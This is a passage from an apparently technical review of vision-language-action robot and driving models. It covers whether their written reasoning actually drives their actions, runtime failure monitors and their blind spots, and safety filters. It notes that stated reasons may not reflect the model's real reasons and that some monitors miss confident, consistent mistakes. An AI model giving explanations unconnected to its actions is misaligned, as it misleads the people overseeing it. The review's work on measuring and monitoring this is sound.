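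Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite combination. Changing the meaning of its text had the largest effect of the four models, yet its stated direction matched its path no more often than chance. Part of this mismatch may come from the scoring, because the team judged direction by the side on which the path ended. A car that moved slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend could therefore count as having gone right. Even so, a reader could have learned almost nothing from the stated direction about which side the path would end on.

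ORION's low figures may be partly due to its design. Its planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the text itself, so the text can influence the planner only through that summary.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but how weak the coupling looks depends on the comparison, and blanking the cameras is an extreme change. The most effective edit to the reasoning moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. A sideways shift that large would be more than half the width of a typical lane, but the car might instead have stopped 2.1 metres earlier or later. The measurement doesn't show whether the car moved in the way the new text described.

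In a separate experiment, the team took an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from the camera images, and ran the model again. AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models stopped mentioning the erased objects, so their text responds to what the cameras show. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a move to the right to a move to the left, while its path stayed almost the same. The team found such cases by inspection and doesn't report how common they are.

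### Knowing the causes and driving well

A driving model might write poor reasons because it can't identify what affects the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes. The questions covered which objects were affecting the car, what would happen if a light turned red, and whether the car would have continued if the light had been red.

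The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, and four of the 13 models did worse than guessing. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in the planned path (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA, for example, had the lowest path error but ranked seventh on the questions.

This correlation is weaker evidence about cause than an intervention, because it compares different models instead of changing one model's text. With 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5. The result does show that a model's good driving is not evidence that its explanations are good.

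Chembu and colleagues also replaced some models' reasoning in a single scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same whatever the text recommended, as did that of another model, OpenREAD, when it had the camera images. But Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to changed reasoning on average across Manalu and colleagues' 349 scenes, so one scene can't show how a model behaves in general.

### Deciding before explaining

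In some tasks, changing a driving model's written reasoning greatly affects what it does. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a model from the Chinese car maker Li Auto on choosing a navigation command, such as a direction, and on drawing a path to a target as a series of points. They gave the model wrong reasoning while keeping the images and the network the same.

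| Reasoning supplied | Navigation score (higher is better) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Reasoning unrelated to the scene | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| Plausible reasoning with wrong directions | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

The navigation score is an F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken commands. It collapsed in both cases, while the path error rose by no more than 17 centimetres. The model therefore relied heavily on its text for navigation commands but very little for the path.

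Lin and colleagues then trained the model to decide first and explain afterwards. Its navigation score rose to 74.50%, slightly above the 73.49% of a version trained without reasoning, and its path error fell to 1.80 metres, slightly below that version's 1.82. On LIBERO-90, OpenVLA succeeded 62.0% of the time without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding about training.

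Reasoning first still helped a less capable version of the driving model, raising its navigation score from 63.73% to 68.89%. For the strongest version, reasoning first led to a small loss, but it led to a small gain when the reasoning was better written. So whether reasoning should come first depends on the model and on how well its reasoning is written.

A robot that chooses an action before explaining it is harder to oversee. The explanation can't have caused the choice, so correcting the explanation doesn't change the movement it describes. The explanation might describe the action accurately, because the model has already chosen the action when it writes, but the stated reason may not be the real one.

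### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues asked whether training that improves a model's driving also improves the reasons it states. For 200 examples, an annotator compared a version of Alpamayo trained on demonstrations with one refined further by reinforcement learning. The refined version's sideways position improved most reliably when its stated reasons also improved, but its path often improved when the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. They call the link between driving and stated reasons inconclusive, which is reasonable for 200 examples split into several groups.

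They then built Pinocchio, a separate network that estimates the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that each of the five pairs is consistent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for its training. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Apart from a term for the format of the text, the driving planner's reward was

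$$\text{reward} = -\,\text{path error} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log \hat{c}_i$$

The logarithm gives a clear contradiction a large penalty. The planner's penalty is about 0.1 for a pair with a 90% chance of being consistent, and 4.6 for one with a 1% chance. Developers can use this score throughout training without altering the text.

The team tested the planner on about 20,000 German driving scenes after training it on American ones:

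| Training | Average path error | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Adding Pinocchio's score to the reward raised consistency by 18 points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but nearly four in ten outputs still contained an inconsistency, and the path error grew by about 4%. Most of the score's advantage over the reference-reasoning method was in the two pairs that involve the movement. Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

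Foutter and colleagues also used an image model to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 31.8% of them and its text in 18.2%. It both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The team calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are about five scenes and three, so chance could easily explain the difference.

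The path responded to the hazard in about 21 scenes and the text in about 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted appropriately to a hazard that its text did not deal with. Unless the car slowed down for some other reason, the images must have affected the path without passing through the stated reasoning, even after training for consistency.

### Where the text has the most influence

Restoring correct reasoning had a large effect on DeepThinkVLA's arm, while most changes of meaning had a small effect on the driving models' paths. This may be because text matters much more when it alone specifies the goal than when the scene already determines the action. The LIBERO-Goal images don't show whether the task is "turn on the stove" or one of the other nine. On a road, the lane markings, the traffic and the car's speed often leave only a few sensible paths.

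Trinh and colleagues propose this rule for LIBERO. Extending it to driving is an inference from separate experiments, none of which set out to test it. Their own results support it within LIBERO. They measured how much success DeepThinkVLA lost when its instruction was correct but its reasoning was wrong:

| Group of tasks | What the words have to supply | Success lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | The goal itself | 19.3 |
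| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | Little, because the scene usually fixes the task | 4.7 |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 |

The loss was about three times as large in LIBERO-Goal as in any other group. The differences among the other three groups were small, and Trinh and colleagues did not test them statistically. Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the instructions.

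Lin and colleagues' two driving tasks also fit this explanation. Wrong reasoning ruined the choice of direction, which the scene might not settle at a junction with several roads, but barely affected the path to a target that the cameras could show. However, the difference may come from the form of the answer rather than from how much the scene reveals. A navigation command is a word or two that the model can take almost directly from its reasoning, while a path consists of numbers that the reasoning doesn't contain.

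The scene can't be the whole explanation. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture and faced the same scenes, yet changing the meaning of the stated reasons moved the path by 7% of the camera effect in one and 17% in the other. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models differ only in their later training, which for Alpamayo-1.5 included reinforcement learning. A proper test of the scene's role would keep the policy, the type of output and the amount of text the same, and vary only whether the scene reveals the goal.

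If the explanation is right, correcting a robot's text should work best for choices that the scene leaves open, such as which of three mugs to take, and less reliably for movements that the scene strongly suggests. An owner who changes "carry on to the sink" to "wait for the child to pass" can't assume that the arm will stop, so developers need to test such corrections separately.

### Reasoning as a warning sign

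A robot's stated reasons can be useful evidence about its movement even when they don't affect that movement. For example, experimenters tested Alpamayo-R1 in 1,996 driving scenarios by adding noise or fog to the camera images, or making the lighting extreme, and comparing the model's output with its output for the clean images. The planned path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

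The text can hardly have caused most of that difference. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, changing the meaning of the same model's text moved its path by at most about half a metre on average beyond the effect of a paraphrase, and by at most 1.3 metres at the path's end. The scenes and measurements were not identical, but this effect is far too small to explain a gap of almost 18 metres. The degraded images more probably disturbed both the text and the path.

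A changed reason could therefore be a sign that the robot has misread the scene. It would be an imperfect sign, because the correlation between a changed reason and the size of the path's deviation was 0.53 across individual runs. A car in real fog also has no clean image to compare against. It could compare its reasons from one moment to the next, but the reason should change when a child steps into the road. It could also run the model on slightly altered copies of the same image. An unchanged reason doesn't guarantee a safe path either, since a deviation of 4.1 metres is more than the width of most traffic lanes.

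## Detecting failure during a task and asking for help

A runtime monitor can check for failure without relying on a robot's written reasons, which are an unreliable warning sign and which many robots don't produce. It computes a failure score from one or more other signals, usually several times a second, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What a monitor can read

| Signal | Strength | Blind spot |
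|---|---|---|
| The policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes between image and action | Cheap, and available before the arm moves | Failures that produce ordinary activations; harmless novelty can also raise the score |
| Disagreement between successive action chunks | Needs no examples of failure; catches erratic movement | Mistakes that the robot makes smoothly and consistently |
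| Action uncertainty, the spread among several sampled movements | Catches hesitation | Confident mistakes; slow to compute; two equally good grasps also produce a wide spread |
| A vision-language model's judgement of the camera images | Can notice that the robot has the wrong mug | Slow, and mostly limited to failures that are already visible |
| A world model's forecast of what the sensors should register next | Catches physical surprises, such as a slip | Needs another trained model, whose image forecasts are noisy; misses a wrong action that goes as forecast |

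Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine the first two signals. To find out how unusual the activations are, they use the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Here $f$ is the current set of activations, $\mu$ is their average over the policy's training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they normally vary, individually and together. For a single activation with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 8 would give $d^2 = 9$. A high $d^2$ can reveal an unfamiliar scene while the arm is still moving smoothly. But a new tablecloth might raise $d^2$ without affecting the grasp.

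Action chunks provide the other signal because they overlap. A policy might predict 50 actions, carry out the first five, and then predict another 50 from a new image. The unused part of the old chunk and the start of the new one describe the same moments, so the monitor can compare them:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lvert a^{\text{old}}_i - a^{\text{new}}_i\rvert}{v}$$

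The two $a_i$ terms are the hand positions that the chunks give for the same moment, $M$ is the number of shared moments, and $v$ is how far the hand moves during them. Dividing by $v$ makes a one-centimetre disagreement count for more during a slow, precise movement. Seligmann and colleagues also average the result over time, because a single change of plan may be justified.

This signal misses a robot that keeps making the same mistake. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found in *FailureSpot* that π0 often failed by repeating similar unsuccessful grasps, and that its successive action chunks agreed closely while it did so. The signal also doesn't work in this form for OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping chunks.

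### Setting the threshold

A failure score has no natural threshold, so engineers often use *conformal prediction* to derive one from past successes. They collect $n$ successful runs and record the highest score in each. They then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

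and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. The highest score of a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places below, between and above the 99 old scores. Ten of those places lie above the threshold, so the new run has a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm.

The method needs enough successful runs. With 20 successes and a rate of 5%, $k$ is 20, so the highest score becomes the threshold, and a single odd run can set it too high. Seligmann and colleagues had this problem with their 20 calibration runs. With only 12 successes, $k$ would be 13, and since there is no thirteenth score, the monitor could never raise an alarm.

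A constant threshold may be a poor fit if the score normally rises at certain points, such as when the fingers close on a mug. Engineers can extend the method to a band over time:

$$h_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

The threshold at time $t$ is $h_t = \mu_t + q w_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that time and $w_t$ measures how much their scores usually vary. To find $q$, the engineers take further successful runs, record each run's largest rise above $\mu_t$ in units of $w_t$, and apply the same rank rule to those numbers. A new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with a probability of about $1-\alpha$. This time-varying threshold works best when runs have similar lengths. Seligmann and colleagues used a constant threshold because the runs in one of their tasks varied too much.

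The guarantee covers only false alarms. On average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new successful runs will raise one, if they resemble the calibration runs. A single set of 99 calibration runs could easily produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 7% or 13%. Differences between the new runs and the calibration runs matter even more. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a target false-alarm rate of 20% in simulation and measured 19% on familiar tasks but 37% on new ones.

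This method does not limit the number of missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy the guarantee, and at $\alpha = 10\%$ it would catch only about 10% of failures.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 5% of them. Its monitor detects 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It will raise 40 true alarms for the 50 failures and 95 false ones for the 950 successes, so only 30% of its alarms will be true. If $\pi$ is the share of tasks that fail and $D$ is the share of failures detected, the share of true alarms is

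$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

The same monitor gives very different results on robots that fail more or less often:

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 352 | 56 | 86% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first row gives the failure rate of Figure's robot in 30 unfamiliar homes. As a robot becomes more reliable, each alarm is more likely to be false unless the monitor also improves. Engineers can lower the allowed false-alarm rate $\alpha$, but this raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor misses more failures.

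Test results can therefore make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at one setting, at least 71% of their monitor's alarms should be true on a benchmark where about 58% of runs failed. If the robot failed at 5% of its tasks and the monitor's guaranteed rates stayed the same, that minimum would be 8%.

Engineers also need to calibrate a monitor for whole jobs on complete jobs rather than individual steps. If they calibrate it to a 10% false-alarm rate for each step, a flawless 20-step job has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent.

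### How many failures the monitors catch

Gu, Ju and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2025, and several later monitors are designed to improve on it. It uses a small network that takes the activations just before the policy's final layer and estimates at every moment whether the run will end in failure. Developers train the network on successful and failed runs and set its threshold with a conformal band.

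Ma and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation on long LIBERO tasks, training it on three tasks and testing it on seven others. They measured how often a failed run received a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The better of SAFE's two versions reached 68% for π0, 73% for π0-FAST and 57% for OpenVLA. Their own monitor, FailureSpot, reached 82%, 83% and 56%. FailureSpot is first trained on rough signs of trouble in the actions, such as inconsistent chunks or an arm that barely moves. People then label the moment of failure in the few runs that are hardest for it to classify.

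The best evidence from real robots comes from Seligmann and colleagues, whose monitor needs no failed runs for training. They tested it with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six tasks, making about 80 attempts per policy on each task. The monitor raises an alarm if either the activations or the disagreement between chunks crosses its own threshold. The table gives results for five of the tasks.

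| Task | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 82% | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| Drawer | 69% | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Kitchen | 89% | 12% | 100% | 14% |
| Stacking a T shape | 66% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Mixer | 33% | 0% | 92% | 17% |

When π0.5 had to stack the T shape, combining activations and disagreement detected 66% of failures, compared with 53% for activations alone and 35% for disagreement alone. The combination also allows more false alarms, up to 10%, because each threshold allows 5%. The measured rates were well above 10% on some tasks, though they are imprecise because few successful runs remained after calibration.

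The monitor added only one to three milliseconds to each decision. Another method, which sampled 32 possible movements and measured their spread, caught 77% of π0.5's failures on the mixer task, compared with 33% for the monitor. But it was too slow to run on the robot in real time, so the team applied it to recordings.

Seligmann and colleagues expect their monitor to miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither signal necessarily changes. They suggest adding a vision-language model for these cases. That model could run alongside the monitor at a slower rate, since there is usually more time to correct a robot carrying the wrong mug than one losing its grip.

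### New tasks and changed conditions

A policy is most likely to fail when conditions change, which is also when the monitor's calibration is least reliable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this by using runs under changed conditions to train and calibrate a SAFE-style monitor. They add distracting objects and reword the instructions, then run the policy again without changing it.

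The tests used a real robot arm and included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting poses. The reported F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, is averaged over nine thresholds.

| Method | Real robot, π0 | Real robot, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

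SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies. With π0, however, raising an alarm on every run would have scored higher than any version of either method. That approach would be useless because it would interrupt every task. It scores well because more than half of the attempts failed and the average includes strict thresholds at which a real monitor misses many failures. The comparison still shows that a monitor can improve on SAFE and be far from dependable.

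Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a monitor entirely in simulation and calibrated it on real runs. It did better than one trained and calibrated only on their smaller set of real runs. This could save developers from having to make a real robot fail hundreds of times. They would still need to anticipate changes in conditions, since the monitor may do worse under conditions missing from its data.

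Podolinsky and colleagues try to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Their method tests many thresholds on both successful and failed runs, and accepts one only with strong statistical evidence that it meets both targets. In simulation, the targets were at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time. The method found an acceptable threshold in 7 of 14 experiments. All seven thresholds met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target.

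The second guarantee lets engineers learn before deployment when a monitor can't meet their requirements, at least for tasks like those in the calibration data. It did not make the monitor better at detecting failures. On new tasks, the accepted thresholds caught 37% of failures in time, and ordinary conformal calibration with a 10% target caught 35%, both with 16% false alarms.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

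If a robot is about to drop a mug, an alarm is most useful before the mug falls, but many tests measure only whether the alarm came before the end of the run. To measure timing properly, someone has to mark when each failure began.

Ma and colleagues did this by hand, frame by frame. They argue that SAFE learns poor timing because its developers label every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was still doing well. In two of their examples, SAFE's alarm came too early in one and too late in the other. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure, but very early alarms could offset late ones in that average. The timing is also given as a share of each run's length, so it doesn't show how many seconds a robot would have to respond.

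Podolinsky and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about labels. They label every moment before the mistake as a sign of failure and leave out everything after it, so that the monitor learns what leads up to a mistake instead of what one looks like. On their larger simulated benchmark, other ways of labelling reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average, but on a smaller one the differences were slight. The disagreement may arise because Ma and colleagues want to locate the start of a failure, while Podolinsky and colleagues want to forecast it.

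Podolinsky and colleagues score a monitor by the share of failures it catches by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20.

| Tasks not used in training | Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor | SAFE | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 40 | 42 | 20 |
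| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 47 | 46 | 26 |
| Simulation, new skill | 39 | 30 | 20 |
| Real robot, new task | 26 | 25 | not tested |

The SAFE column gives the better of its two versions. FailureSpot's low scores should be read with caution because its code was not public and Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild it from the published description. The clearest gain over SAFE is on new skills. On the real robot, both monitors scored little better than chance, although those results are noisy because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successful runs.

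A Gemini model marked when each failure began, and an alarm at exactly that moment counts as early. To test how much this timing mattered, the team moved every marked start one or two seconds later. The ranking in the larger simulated benchmark stayed the same, but on the real robot, SAFE overtook the team's monitor after a one-second shift.

The monitor is fast enough to keep up with the robot. It needs about a tenth of a millisecond per decision on a graphics card, and the real robot made a decision every 120 milliseconds. But failed grasps, which made up 57% of the real robot's failures, began 4.7 seconds into the run on average. Even an alarm at the very start would usually give a person only about that long to look at the camera images, understand the problem and respond. The robot therefore has to pause by itself and let the person decide afterwards.

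Current monitors can give useful early warnings on familiar tasks, but not dependably on new ones. In the seven simulated experiments where Podolinsky and colleagues found an acceptable threshold, their monitor caught 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks and raised false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

### What the robot does after an alarm

Retrying takes the least effort, but a robot that has missed a handle three times from the same angle will probably miss it again. It should therefore change something before retrying, for example by backing away and approaching from another side.

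*Replanning* is useful when a step has become impossible or pointless, but the robot needs to know what went wrong, and an alarm alone doesn't provide that information. *Stopping* makes sense when another movement could do harm, provided that the robot can stop safely.

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, a wrong object or a lack of progress, to help choose a response. On new tasks in simulation, its top prediction was right 20% to 26% of the time, with each type counting equally. Its top three predictions included the right type 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% for always predicting the three most common types. These predictions are too inaccurate for choosing a repair automatically, but they could support a cautious rule, such as stopping whenever any of the top three is a dangerous type of failure.

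The team also demonstrated corrections. In one simulated run, the robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong side of a dish drainer. The alarm paused it, software moved the hand towards the correct side, and the policy then finished the task. On the real arm, a similar correction rescued a failing attempt to pick up a toy mushroom. In both cases the alarm came early enough to save the task, but the team did not evaluate the corrections systematically, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

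### Asking when several options remain plausible

Some failures are easier to prevent if the robot asks a question before it moves. If someone asks for "the blue mug" and there are two, monitoring the arm's movements won't reveal which one the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask.

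In KnowNo, a language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. Suppose it gives 50% to the mug on the left, 42% to the mug on the right and 5% to a blue bowl. KnowNo discards every option below a cut-off, say 20%. Two options remain, so the robot asks which mug to take. If the left mug had received 93%, it would have been the only remaining option, and the robot would have picked it up without asking.

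Engineers set the cut-off using example instructions for which people have marked the correct step. They record the probability the model gave each correct step and apply the rank rule to these probabilities. They can choose the cut-off so that the correct step stays on the list for at least 90% of new instructions like the examples.

KnowNo limits how often the robot discards the right option, but not how often it asks for help. This differs from conformal calibration of an alarm, which limits unnecessary interruptions but not missed failures. KnowNo's guarantee holds even with a poor language model, but the cut-off is then lower, so more options stay on the list and the robot asks more questions. The guarantee covers only the choice of step, so the robot may still drop the mug after choosing the correct one.

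Robots can also ask for help during a movement. In Diff-DAgger, a 2025 method that Seligmann and colleagues adapted for comparison, the robot calls an expert when its proposed action poorly matches what the policy learned in training. As in DAgger, the expert's corrections become training data, so a request can help with the current task and make later requests less likely. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using SAFECAST's alarms in the same way but have not tested this.

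### The load on the people asked

Suppose one person supervises a group of robots that together do 1,000 tasks in an eight-hour shift. The 135 alarms calculated earlier would average one every three and a half minutes. If each took two minutes to resolve, the supervisor would spend four and a half hours of the shift on alarms, including more than three hours on robots that were doing fine. If the alarms came at random times, more than half would arrive while the supervisor was busy with an earlier one, so each robot would need a safe way to wait.

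In a home, the supervisor may be the owner, who bought the robot to save time. The owner may also start dismissing alarms after several false ones, or answer wrongly. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person gives the right answer. Seligmann, Ma, Rajaprakash and their colleagues all leave human intervention to future work, so their detection rates don't show how many failures a person would prevent.

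The right number of alarms depends on how bad a failure would be. If 30% of alarms are true and a person can prevent every failure that the monitor detects, responding is worthwhile only when a failure is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an interruption. A failure with a wine glass or a pan of hot oil is easily that bad, but a badly folded towel probably isn't. A household robot could therefore use a sensitive threshold in the kitchen and a much less sensitive one for the laundry.

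## Safety filters, fallback controllers and safe stopping

A safety filter checks every command before it reaches the motors and changes any that would take the robot outside its safe set. It therefore acts earlier than an alarm, which may come too late to prevent a failure. The filter doesn't require information about how the policy works or whether the task is going well.

### How a control barrier function limits movement

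Many recent filters for learned policies use a *control barrier function*. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, which describes the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the robot has room to spare, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that keeps the robot inside. In its simplest form it is

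$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may use up its remaining room quickly when there is plenty of it, slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to stay 0.5 metres away from a person who is standing still. If $d$ is the distance between them, $h = d - 0.5$, and the condition limits the speed $v$ at which the robot approaches:

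$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the speed limit is 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.5 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. A robot that always moves at its limit keeps slowing down and never quite reaches a distance of 0.5 metres. A larger $\alpha$ lets it keep its speed until it is much closer.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem. Among all the commands $u$ that satisfy the condition, it picks the one nearest to the policy's command:

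$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

If the policy commands 1.3 m/s towards the person and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter reduces only the speed towards the person, to 1.0 m/s. It does not change commands that already satisfy the condition.

Ames and colleagues show that a robot that starts inside the safe set and obeys the condition stays there. If noise pushes it out, it returns by obeying the same condition. The result assumes that the model of the robot's motion is correct and that $h$ describes the real scene.

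If the robot estimates the distance to the person at 1.5 metres when it is really 1.1, the filter allows 1.0 m/s when the limit should be 0.6 m/s. If the error persists, the robot can pass every check and keep approaching until its estimate is nearly 0.5 metres and the person is actually about 0.1 metres away. To guard against this, engineers can subtract the largest plausible error from each estimate. With an allowance of 0.4 metres, a reading of 1.5 metres gives the correct limit of 0.6 m/s, but the robot also moves more slowly than necessary when its estimate is accurate. An allowance does not help if the robot fails to detect the person.

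The person's own speed also counts towards the limit. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the robot may advance at only 0.2 m/s. If the person walks at 1.4 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s, and if there is a wall behind it, no permitted command exists. Designers have chosen very different responses to this situation. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that makes an emergency stop. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) records the problem and carries out the policy's original command.

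### What filters cost in tests with learned policies

Agarwal put a filter around π0.5 and tested it in simulation with an object that the robot was supposed to leave alone. A vision-language model identifies this hazard at the start, a detector locates it, and software encloses it in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter keeps these five away from the hazard's ellipsoid, which a tracker moves along with the object. The hazard moved in five of the six test conditions.

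Park and colleagues track every object in the scene and read from π0.5's internal attention which one it is reaching for, so that the filter treats only the others as obstacles. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their $h$ is the solution of Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f, \quad f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

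which behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls and furniture stay at zero. It is positive throughout the free space and falls smoothly to zero at every surface, whatever the shape of the clutter.

All three used versions of SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks. The table compares π0.5 without and with each filter.

| Test | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
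|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, six conditions | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, all tasks, still obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, Object tasks only | 73.2% → 5.8% | 49.5% → 39.0% | 20.8% → 38.2% |
| Park and colleagues, Spatial tasks, moving obstacles | 84.5% → 29.0% | 86.5% → 66.5% | 14.5% → 54.5% |
| Park and colleagues, Goal tasks, moving obstacles | 90.0% → 30.5% | 79.0% → 86.0% | 9.0% → 63.5% |

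The teams count collisions differently, so the figures are best compared within a row. Agarwal counts any movement of the hazard of more than about a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contacts between robot and hazard are counted, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

In every row, the filter prevented most collisions and raised the rate of collision-free success. Its effect on ordinary task success ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 20. A filter can improve task success by preventing collisions that sometimes ruin an attempt, but it can also block the only approach the policy has learned. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the arm keep reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching. The policy doesn't account for the filter's changes to its commands, so it doesn't try another approach.

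Agarwal found no statistically significant difference in overall success, but the test could not rule out a loss of more than three points. With stationary obstacles, a version of the filter raised the share of attempts that failed without a collision from 1.5% to 21.9%. Many attempts that would have ended in accidents therefore failed harmlessly, which is safer, but the robot still did not clear the table.

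Agarwal also ran the policy on a small physical arm, 16 times with the filter and 16 times without, while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 filtered attempts and 11 unfiltered ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed the placement 11 times with the filter and 13 times without, but that difference could easily be random.

### Why collisions remain

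Outdated obstacle positions can cancel a safety filter's benefit. On the Goal tasks with moving obstacles, Park and colleagues also tested a filter that received perfect obstacle positions at the start and never updated them. Its collision rate was 90.5%, no better than the 90.0% without a filter.

Better perception would not remove every collision. When the hazard in Agarwal's tests moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the collision rate fell from 46.0% without the filter to 22.4% with it, and to 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and position. Collisions remain for other reasons. For example, the elbow and upper arm were unprotected, and the filter only approximates how the arm's links move. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction as a measured result and doesn't claim a guarantee for moving hazards.

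A filter can also protect the wrong thing. In six of 624 attempts, a plausible but incorrect name for the hazard led Agarwal's system to guard a different object. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the protected shape, their collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Their simulated tests took the obstacles' identities from the simulator, so a real kitchen would be harder. Their physical arm mapped its workspace with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one trial, it completed a pick-and-place task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. This shows that the method can run on a real robot but doesn't establish its failure rate.

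### Handing control to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* architecture replaces the policy when it can no longer be trusted, whereas a filter adjusts the policy's commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs. Engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the task. For example, a controller that can only stop the kitchen robot could serve as the safe controller for a policy that clears tables.

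The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still rescue the situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a procedure:

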